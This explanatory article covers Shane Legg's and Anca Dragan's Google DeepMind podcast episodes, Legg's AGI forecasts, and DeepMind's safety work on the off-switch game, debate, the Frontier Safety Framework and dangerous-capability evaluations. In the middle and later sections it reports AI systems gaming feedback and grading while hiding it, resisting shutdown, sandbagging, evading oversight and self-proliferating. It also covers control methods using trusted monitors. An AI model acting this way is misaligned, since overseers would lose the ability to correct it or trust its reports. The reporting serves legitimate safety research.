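# Shane Legg and Anca Dragan on AGI Safety in Google DeepMind: The Podcast

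## The podcast and Shane Legg's 2022 episode

The research lab Google DeepMind commissions and publishes *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, a series of interviews about artificial intelligence (AI). The mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry has presented it since August 2019, when the lab was still called DeepMind. Shane Legg, who co-founded the lab, and Anca Dragan, who leads its AI safety work, have both been guests. Their three episodes cover when AI might match the generality of human intelligence, what could go wrong, and how the lab is preparing.

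### The series and the two guests

DeepMind made the series for people who are curious about AI but have no technical background. In *Welcome to the DeepMind podcast*, published at the launch, Fildes and Christie (2019) wrote that the lab kept hearing the same questions at science festivals and talks, including whether AI is safe. Most of the interviewees were DeepMind staff, which they described as a practical decision that made recording easier. The first season had eight episodes, and a second season of nine followed in early 2022. Episodes in those seasons usually featured several researchers, but by 2024 the usual format was a long conversation with one guest.

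| Episode | Date | Length | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road to AGI | 15 February 2022 | 32 min 58 s | Legg, with Doina Precup, David Silver and Jackson Broshear |
| AI Safety...Ok Doomer | 28 August 2024 | 38 min 11 s | Dragan |
| The Arrival of AGI | 11 December 2025 | 47 min 38 s | Legg |

The 2022 episode seems to have been Legg's first. His name does not appear in the credits of the first 2019 episode or in Google DeepMind's notes for episodes 3 to 8 of that season, although the reading list for one of those episodes, "Towards the future", included a talk and a paper by him.

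Google DeepMind commissions *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* and publishes the edited result, though the blurb promises "No hype. No spin". These three episodes include no outside critic, so when a guest says that a safety method works, listeners have only the lab's word for it and have to look elsewhere for evidence. The interviews are much better evidence of what senior staff believed, or at least were willing to say in public, on a known date, which is most of what a reader needs when the claim is a forecast.

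Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities are general in the way human intelligence is. An AGI could learn a new card game, translate a letter and plan a holiday, whereas AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. Definitions vary. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg described AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Legg now also uses the term "minimal AGI" for a lower bar, an agent that can do what people typically can. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

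Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want or value. It is hard partly because designers have to express what people want as something a machine can measure, and a capable system may then satisfy that measure without doing what people wanted. In a 2025 episode with Silver, a DeepMind researcher, Fry gave the example of an algorithm that only minimises a person's resting heart rate, which would do very well by stopping the person's heart.

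Legg was a software engineer before he went back to university in 2003 for a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. His thesis was titled *Machine Super Intelligence*. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 the two of them founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was its chief scientist until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023, and has been chief AGI scientist since. According to TIME, he also led the technical team working to ensure that powerful AI behaves as its makers intend, and he put the chance of solving that problem by 2028 at 70%.

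Dragan leads AI safety and alignment at the lab. The reading list for her episode reflects that role and includes the Frontier Safety Framework, which is the lab's policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and a paper on testing models for such capabilities.

### Legg's forecasts before the podcast

Legg had been publishing forecasts for years before Fry interviewed him. The fullest is in a blog post from the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that he had now tried to state this as a probability distribution. The most likely year was about 2025, and the mean was 2028, later because he gave some weight to the 2030s. His 90% credibility region ran from 2018 to 2036.

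Legg based these numbers on arguments about hardware and algorithms. He extrapolated fifty years of supercomputer records to about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore". For the algorithms, he drew on neuroscience. He thought the brain looked like a fairly sensible AGI design, with a reinforcement learning system (one that learns from reward) that researchers already understood in outline. He considered the cortex the hard part and did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to do its job.

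Carl Shulman objected in the comments that other people with comparable knowledge did not share these estimates, so to justify putting 90% on an eighteen-year window, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly, and Legg replied that he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

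Legg kept his forecast unchanged at the end of 2010 and again at the end of 2011, now describing it as a log-normal distribution (a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. Counting from 2010, those two figures imply a median of about 2027. In 2011 he added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt. Nobody had built quite that by the end of 2019, but DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images and control a robot arm, came close in 2022.

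Also in 2011, Legg answered questions about AI risk for the forum LessWrong. Assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. People usually quote the 2028 date. TIME reports Legg as saying that he first made this prediction more than two decades ago, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the 2009 post, however, the old date is 2025, and he gets 2028 only by working out an average. The late end of his forecast moved more, from at most a 10% chance after 2036 in the 2009 post to a 10% chance after 2050 in the 2011 answers.

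The interviewer also asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg thought that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. A range that wide is closer to a refusal to estimate than to a forecast, so it would be a mistake to quote either end as his number. He was firmer on priorities, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

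Legg did not think the answer was to prove AI safe before building it. Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, he said, so an abstract analysis of its dangers would be very shaky. But he had also described how this could go wrong, in a talk to an audience of 50 in London on 31 October 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) reported on the talk. On the last slide, Legg supposed that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, that the promising ones would get time on the largest supercomputers, and that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI". Friendly AI was the name at the time for a framework that would keep an AI safe for humanity however intelligent it became.

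### "The road to AGI"

The notes for DeepMind's episode *The road to AGI* (2022) list three questions for Legg: why he thinks AGI is possible, when it will arrive and what it could look like. In 2009, he had argued essentially that AGI is possible because the brain is already a working design, and that each hint from neuroscience narrows the search. By 2022 he could also point to a decade of results. He told Fry that if the next ten years brought progress comparable to the last ten, "maybe there's some chance that we will have an AGI in a decade". If not, he thought it might take three decades or so.

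Fry introduced the forecast by saying that Legg had been quietly making predictions for over 20 years. Legg said he had always felt that "somewhere around 2030-ish it was about a 50-50 chance", and that this still seemed reasonable. That is a fair rounding of his record, though slightly late, as his median in 2011 was 2028. His "three decades or so" from 2022 lands near 2050, the date of his old 90% figure. Few forecasters in the field have changed their dates so little over so long. What counts as AGI in his forecasts is less fixed, since "roughly human level AGI" in 2009 and "AGI" in 2022 are loose descriptions, and he had yet to say on the podcast exactly what would qualify. He had specified this by December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), where he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

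Legg also said that ten or twelve years earlier, people in the field had considered the whole notion of AGI "lunatic fringe" and would roll their eyes and walk away. He said this had happened to him several times, and that some of those people had later applied for jobs at DeepMind. He was saying much the same at the time, which makes his account harder to discount as a founder's story about being right early. In the comments under his 2009 post, he wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear of being labelled cranks. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, recommended the post but argued that Legg's search for the right algorithms was misconceived, because human intelligence is not algorithmic.

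Much of the rest of the episode was about reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper that Silver co-wrote, proposes that this kind of trial and error could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence if the environment is rich enough. On this hypothesis, a system would develop perception, memory, planning and the rest because it needs them to earn reward in a complicated world, so nobody would have to design them one by one.

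Silver's team had a strong example in MuZero, a system that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given the rules. From play, MuZero learns a model of the game that predicts how good a position is, which moves look promising and what reward will follow. It uses this model to search ahead before each move. In the 2011 interview, Legg was asked what milestone would put human-level AI within about five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. MuZero achieved a good part of the learning but not the transfer, since DeepMind trained it afresh for each game.

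Raia Hadsell, then the lab's director of robotics, doubted that reward was enough. She told Fry that rewards are hard to design, and that it is hard to imagine a single one so all-consuming that it would drive the learning of everything else. Silver thought this slightly missed the point. He suggested that almost any reward might do if the environment were complex enough, and said it was fine for future AIs to have different targets, such as controlling satellites, sailing boats or winning at chess. He conceded that the idea was a hypothesis and that he could not guarantee that powerful enough algorithms exist.

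Very little of this was about safety. DeepMind's description of the episode does not mention it, and none of the six items of further reading is explicitly about it. A listener new to Legg would have learnt when he expected AGI, but probably not that he had once ranked AI as the century's greatest danger.

### The response

The episode, "The road to AGI", drew little response. The main one was William Kiely's LessWrong post *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), which transcribed passages from it and from the season's last episode, an interview with Hassabis. The passages from "The road to AGI" were Legg's remarks on timing and on the lunatic fringe, and Silver's exchange with Hadsell. The post's excerpts about risk all came from Hassabis, who expected AGI within a decade or two and said that, as it got close, it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail.

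Hardly anyone in the comments discussed Legg's forecast, perhaps because the forum had known it for a decade. Silver's remarks worried them more. One reader thought he sounded as if he wanted to build general intelligence whatever its goals, ignoring the risk that those goals would be bad for people. Another replied that if almost any reward leads to general abilities, as Silver argued, it should also lead to power-seeking, which is useful for almost any goal. That would make an AI that ruins the world to make paperclips entirely possible. I think this is the right objection to what Silver said, though he was answering a question about how intelligence arises, not which goals are safe.

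Other readers doubted Hassabis's pause. One asked why the work should wait until AI systems began to feel strange, if AGI might be less than ten years off. Another predicted that Google would ignore DeepMind's safety committee once a lot of money was at stake.

Scene Wiki's *Shane Legg*, an archive page on his appearances in the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows that the blog linked to the excerpts in July 2022. The blog quoted Legg as saying "maybe we will have an AGI in a decade", but left out his "some chance" and the three decades he had allowed if that didn't happen.

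## Anca Dragan's 2024 episode on alignment and oversight

Fry's interview with Anca Dragan came out on 28 August 2024, two and a half years after Legg's first, and was entirely about safety. The official description, Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), lists the questions as whether AI can work for everyone, how to prevent existential threats and why alignment is so important. An outside compilation, *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, paraphrases seven of her points. The paraphrases are enough to follow her argument but leave out much of her reasoning. Her papers and other talks fill in some of the gaps.

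### Designing safety in from the start

Dragan told Fry that safety has to be in the specification from the beginning. She compared this to ordering a bridge. The customer asks for one that is safe and can carry the traffic, and the engineers don't build it first and add safety later. Her team was applying this to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. She described the team's mission as ensuring that Gemini and its more capable successors robustly do what individuals and societies want.

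The comparison is imperfect because a bridge engineer can write down the load a bridge must carry and calculate whether it will hold, but nobody can write down what people want from an AI model in that way. Much of Dragan's research as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was about this problem. She worked on robots that have to find out what a person wants while helping that person.

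### When the objective is wrong

According to *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, Dragan complained in a 2023 talk that roboticists had long pretended a robot's reward "falls from the sky". In practice the reward is in somebody's head, and the robot never observes it directly. Designers have to guess it, and a wrong guess can lead to results like those in Fry's example of the heart-rate algorithm.

The problem remains with large language models, but in a different form. In another talk, from 2024, Dragan said that a capable model may well know what people want, but that developers have no way to extract this knowledge and make it the target of training. Instead, they collect human feedback and train the model to earn good ratings. For example, if the feedback rewards code changes that get deployed, but people want code that works, a capable model can learn to game the feedback. Since it may also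 know that people would disapprove, it has a reason to hide what it is doing.

One possible remedy is to build an AI that allows for the possibility that its objective is wrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain how much the person would value this action.

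Say the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows the true value and vetoes the action if it is bad.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the person's decision | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Waiting is better by 3, the expected harm that the veto prevents. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of the action, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0), the best the robot can do alone. The robot therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch working. That reason disappears if the robot is certain of *U*, because it then learns nothing from the person's decision.

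The person in this example never makes a mistake. If they instead make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*. With a 10% error rate that is 6, still better than acting. At 30% it falls to 4, the same as acting, and at 40% the robot does better by ignoring the person. The break-even error rate in this example equals the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only if the person errs less than 5% of the time, so as an AI system becomes better informed, people have to become better judges too, or the system no longer has a reason to defer to them.

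In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey found a more serious problem. If programmers make a mistake in the set of objectives that the robot considers possible, the robot can be uncertain and still have no incentive to obey a shutdown command, because it draws the wrong conclusion from the command. Dragan gave a related warning in 2023 that even small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause catastrophic errors in the reward a machine learns. The game also assumes that the robot wants what the person wants, and developers have no reliable way to train a language model to want this.

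### Present harms and extreme risks

Dragan told Fry that her team worked on both the harms AI already causes and more extreme risks as capabilities grow. She rejected the split between some researchers' work on current harms, often called AI ethics, and others' focus on catastrophe.

The case for treating them together is strongest where they share a cause. A chatbot that flatters users because raters liked flattery has the same fault as a future research agent that hides a failed experiment because its overseers rewarded success, so work on the first could help with the second. But a company can usually find a bad chatbot answer afterwards and correct the model, and it may get no second attempt after an AI system has helped someone make a pathogen. Methods that rely on learning from mistakes don't work for that kind of risk, so one team covering both still has to decide how much time to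 spend on failures nobody has seen yet.

Dragan also said that alignment has to account for people's different values, and that she had set up a team to work out what this means for algorithms. The off-switch game includes only one person. If there were two, one might value the action at +10 and the other at −10, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose veto should count.

### Scalable oversight and debate

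In the off-switch example, the outcome depended on the person's error rate. Scalable oversight aims to keep that rate low when the AI's work is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided. According to the paraphrase in *Lessons from Anca Dragan*, Dragan described it as the question of how to use AI models to make human feedback as good as possible. She added that oversight isn't enough, because a model can't always ask people and must also correctly predict what they would say in new situations.

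In debate, one of the main proposals, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, in the hope that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. For instance, a judge who has no time to read a long contract might still be able to tell which debater is right once one of them points to the relevant clause.

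Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a large test of this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a month before Dragan's episode. They drew 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million calls to language models. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges, standing in for humans, were mostly weaker models. They compared debate with two alternatives. In "consultancy", the judge questions a single AI, which argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In the other, the judge answers alone.

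Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also did better than a judge working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge saw the same material but was less capable than the debaters. These tasks are closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, who expect people to fall behind AI systems in ability even when they have all the documents.

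An earlier study by Akbir Khan and colleagues had looked more encouraging. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and of model judges from 48% to 76%, but only on questions about a story the judges could not read. Kenton's debaters had no special training in debate, so training might improve the mixed results.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked on a known flaw in debate, which is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't find the mistake. In their version, one AI breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Joshua Engels and colleagues got less encouraging results the same year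 when they measured how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. It succeeded less than 14% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved spotting planted flaws in code.

Debate was the best of the four, but it fails in nearly half of cases, so it can't be the only safeguard. In a later essay for the DeepMind Institute, Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah also argued for keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring.

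### The Frontier Safety Framework

Dragan told Fry that the Frontier Safety Framework, which she had helped launch three months earlier, is the lab's approach to catastrophic risks and covers what to monitor and evaluate as more severe capabilities emerge. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of present-day models.

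The central idea is the critical capability level, a point at which a model could cause severe harm unless the lab adds safeguards. Version 1.0 had seven of these levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. It would reach the first research level if it could greatly accelerate AI progress, for example by tripling the pace at which algorithms improve.

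The lab planned to test its models often enough to get a warning before they reached a level. It aimed to test them each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. If a model came close, the lab would choose from two sets of safeguards. Security measures, on a scale from 0 to 4, protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Deployment measures, on a scale from 0 to 3, limit what users can do with the model, from ordinary misuse filters up to restricting access altogether.

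Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommended security for each level; added deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation; more detail on assessing risk |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Added tracked capability levels and a governance section |

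Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It is the risk closest to Dragan's own research, and for a long time it was the least developed part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In version 3.0, the lab called its approach to misalignment "exploratory". It proposed to watch for when a model could reason well enough to undermine human control, but set no explicit criteria for how much of this risk was acceptable. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with the risks from automating AI research. Under this version, the lab also assesses tracked capability levels alongside the critical ones.

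### Testing for dangerous capabilities

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, the episode's other recommended document, describes an early set of the tests that a policy of this kind depends on. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in March 2024, after trying the tests on the first generation of Gemini models.

The tests covered four areas:

- **Persuasion and deception.** Models talked to paid volunteers and tried, for instance, to get them to click a suspicious link or believe something false.
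- **Cybersecurity.** Models tried to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and to find flaws in code.
- **Self-proliferation.** Models attempted steps towards surviving on their own, such as setting up a copy of an AI model on a new server.
- **Self-reasoning.** Models had to work out facts about their own situation, and change their own settings when a task required it.

Phuong's team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. The models had rudimentary abilities in every area and were furthest along in persuasion and deception. They failed almost all the self-proliferation tasks, so scoring them only as pass or fail would have shown little. The researchers also estimated how much help a model would need from a human expert to finish a task, which can show progress from one model to another even when both fail.

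In 2025 Phuong and colleagues published another set of tests, five of whether a model can evade oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation well enough to try. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of each kind. They used these results to argue that it lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, an argument that weakens as models become more capable.

The framework's cybersecurity warnings came sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though the lab judged that it had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, crossed the same threshold and solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the original test set, but none of the 13 in a newer, harder set.

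By autumn 2026, concern about capabilities was affecting releases. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although models were automating some of the work, with people still involved. The assessors also considered whether Argon could recognise a weapons-related test and underperform on purpose, which would make a reassuring score meaningless.

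Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is a small version of the problem Dragan described in 2024, in one of the lab's leading models. Two weeks after that report, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity", a skill that customers want but the framework treats as a danger.

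### Criticism of the framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The episode seems to have prompted little written discussion. Critics focused on the framework, which they had begun criticizing before Fry's interview. The day after the framework's launch, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, called it "weak and unambitious" on the forum LessWrong. His main complaint was that it described what the lab hoped to do but committed the lab to very little.

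Later versions addressed some of this. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 critique, judged the newest version an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and stricter security standard, but found the governance section thin. The same lab builds the model, designs the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable, and the critique objected that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement with limited accountability to anyone outside.

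Outsiders can check some of those decisions if the company publishes its results promptly, and in 2025 Google was slow to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies had promised to be open about how they assess severe risks, including the role of outside bodies in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A short model card followed in mid-April, but it left out the Frontier Safety Framework results. Readers learnt only later that the model had crossed the cybersecurity alert threshold.

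In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google had earlier explained the delay by calling the March release experimental.

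That reply answers the charge that Google hadn't tested the model, but it is weaker on openness. The Seoul text set no deadline for publication, so Google could say it had broken no explicit rule. But the public was already using the model, and labeling it "experimental" doesn't reduce the harm a capable system could do. Google's reporting has since become much fuller. The Argon report is more than 90 pages long and describes independent testing in all three areas of misuse.

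Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at the lab, doubts that this kind of pressure is the best use of outsiders' time. In an interview recorded in December 2025 with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that people trying to influence AI companies should stop chasing commitments and pre-deployment evaluations. He preferred research that a company can use. His example was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that might be working against its developers. One method is to have a weaker, trusted model check the output of a stronger, untrusted one.

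Shah also told Wiblin that AI progress still looked steady, and that he expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient. If he is right, testing just before each release matters less, because results from a few months earlier are a fair guide to the new model. Shah works for a company that would face less scrutiny if outsiders followed his advice. The advice also suits technical researchers better than legislators, who can't write a control protocol but can ask why a safety report is late.

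## What Legg said in 2025 about when AGI will arrive

Legg returned to the podcast on 11 December 2025, nearly four years after his first episode. Fry asked whether AI systems now showed "little sparks" of AGI, and Legg said they showed a lot more than sparks. This time he also explained what would count as AGI and how to test for it.

### Three levels and a test

Legg's lowest level is minimal AGI, which requires an AI to do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do. He told Fry on the podcast that a lower standard would include systems that fail at things we expect of anyone, while a much higher one would exclude many people. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing a new theory in physics. Legg separates the two levels because engineers who can reproduce typical thinking may not yet know how to reproduce exceptional thinking.

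Superintelligence would have the generality of AGI and abilities far beyond any human's. Legg said he had tried several times to define it properly, and that every attempt had significant problems. One starting point is a measure of intelligence that he published with Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this score to define progress in AI. But the score only ranks agents, so someone still has to choose the number at which superintelligence begins, and nobody can calculate the score exactly.

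Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. Testers first give the system a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. If the system fails any of them, it is not minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever it likes. If it finds nothing, Legg would accept that the system is minimal AGI for most practical purposes. The second stage helps protect against developers who train a model to pass the first.

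This standard is stricter than the word "minimal" implies. If testers allowed only one try at each task, hardly any individual would pass the first stage. Someone with a 99% chance of getting each of 1,000 tasks right would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Other definitions of AGI

Legg had already co-written *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which used a less strict scheme to rate AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do.

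| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Closest term of Legg's |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | None |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Minimal AGI |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Full AGI, roughly |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | Superintelligence |

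The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. That makes "Competent" harder to reach than minimal AGI on any one task. But "Competent" requires this performance on only most tasks, while Legg's test requires success on all of them. Morris and colleagues expected the eventual pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. Allowing some failures seems fairer, but testers then have to agree on which failures don't matter.

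They also pointed out that Legg's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) addresses the choice of tasks with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, which could help testers decide what to include in a set of tests.

Fry asked Legg about three rival tests: passing Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions across academic subjects; cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen; and turning $100,000 into $1 million. Legg replied that a trading algorithm that can do nothing else might make the money, while many people would fail. He also objected to any fixed list of tasks, because a system could complete the list and still fail at something almost anybody can do. Morris and colleagues had raised other objections to two of these tests. Cooking requires a robot body, which they didn't consider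 necessary for AGI, and an AI whose only goal is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

### The forecast

Legg confirmed that he still gave minimal AGI a 50-50 chance of arriving by 2028. Earlier in the interview, he guessed that it would take about two years, but said it could take one or five. He expected full AGI "three, four, five, six years later", which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He agreed that full AGI would come within a decade, but gave no probability for it.

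"By 2028" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Legg's guess of two years, made in December 2025, points to the end of 2027, but it was too casual to establish which he meant. The 2009 blog post he cited doesn't establish this either, because it gave 2028 as the mean of his forecast.

Legg repeated the 50% figure to the *Financial Times* in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Nine months had passed, so keeping the same odds already implied slightly faster progress. On 25 November, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

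"Before 2028" is clearer because it excludes 2028. If Legg's earlier forecast ran to the end of 2028, he now gives a higher probability to AGI arriving by a deadline one year earlier. If it ran to the end of 2027, the deadline is the same and the probability has risen by 15 percentage points. Either way, this is a real change for Legg, whose central date had barely moved since 2011.

Demis Hassabis, the lab's chairman, has become even more optimistic. In October 2026 he predicted AGI within two to three years, having said three to five at the start of the year and five to ten before that, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), another Chinese report. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognition, including original thought. One test he suggests is whether an AI with only the science available before Einstein's 1905 papers could work out their results. His definition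 is therefore close to Legg's full AGI, but he expects it to be met by late 2029, at least a year before the range that Legg's 2025 answers imply.

In March 2025 Anthropic, a rival lab, gave an earlier date than Legg, saying it expected AI that matched Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translated this into more concrete predictions and expressed scepticism about the date. Anthropic was describing something far beyond minimal AGI, which illustrates Legg's complaint that people who seem to disagree about timing are often using different definitions.

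### The physical argument for superintelligence

Fry asked whether AI would produce scientific understanding beyond what humans have managed. Legg thought it would, and compared the brain with a data centre.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Signal frequency | About 100 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 100 million |
| Signal speed | About 30 metres per second | 300 million metres per second (light speed) | 10 million |
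| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |

These ratios match his summary of six, seven or maybe eight orders of magnitude, but they don't combine into a measure of how much more intelligent a data centre could be. For example, signals travel 10 million times faster in a data centre than in a brain, but they also have further to go. At 30 metres per second, a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. At light speed, it crosses a 300-metre building in a microsecond, which is 5,000 times faster.

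The argument shows that physics does not limit intelligence to the human level. The brain uses very little power and slow signals, and engineers can use far more power and much faster signals. Legg pointed out that machines already move faster, lift more and see farther than people, and he expects machines to surpass people in reasoning too.

It doesn't show when this will happen, or by what method. The comparison was already lopsided in 2010, when Legg co-founded DeepMind and no program had anything like human generality. Researchers still lacked an understanding of how to use the hardware, and Legg made his prediction conditional on that understanding continuing to develop. He also acknowledged that superintelligence might not be much better than people at some tasks, because of the tasks' computational complexity. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, 10 million times more computing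 power allows only about 23 more items.

The timing may depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He thought it was weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research.

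### The weaknesses Legg named

In December 2025, Legg said AI systems were worse than ordinary people at continual learning and visual reasoning. A new employee doesn't need to know everything at the start but has to pick up skills over time, and AI systems were bad at this. In visual reasoning, a system might misjudge which of two cars was bigger if one was further away, or fail to count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

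Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing the weaknesses in visual reasoning and continual learning. He thought more data of the right kind would help with visual reasoning. Continual learning might need a new design, such as one that stores new information in a kind of episodic memory and gradually trains it into the underlying model.

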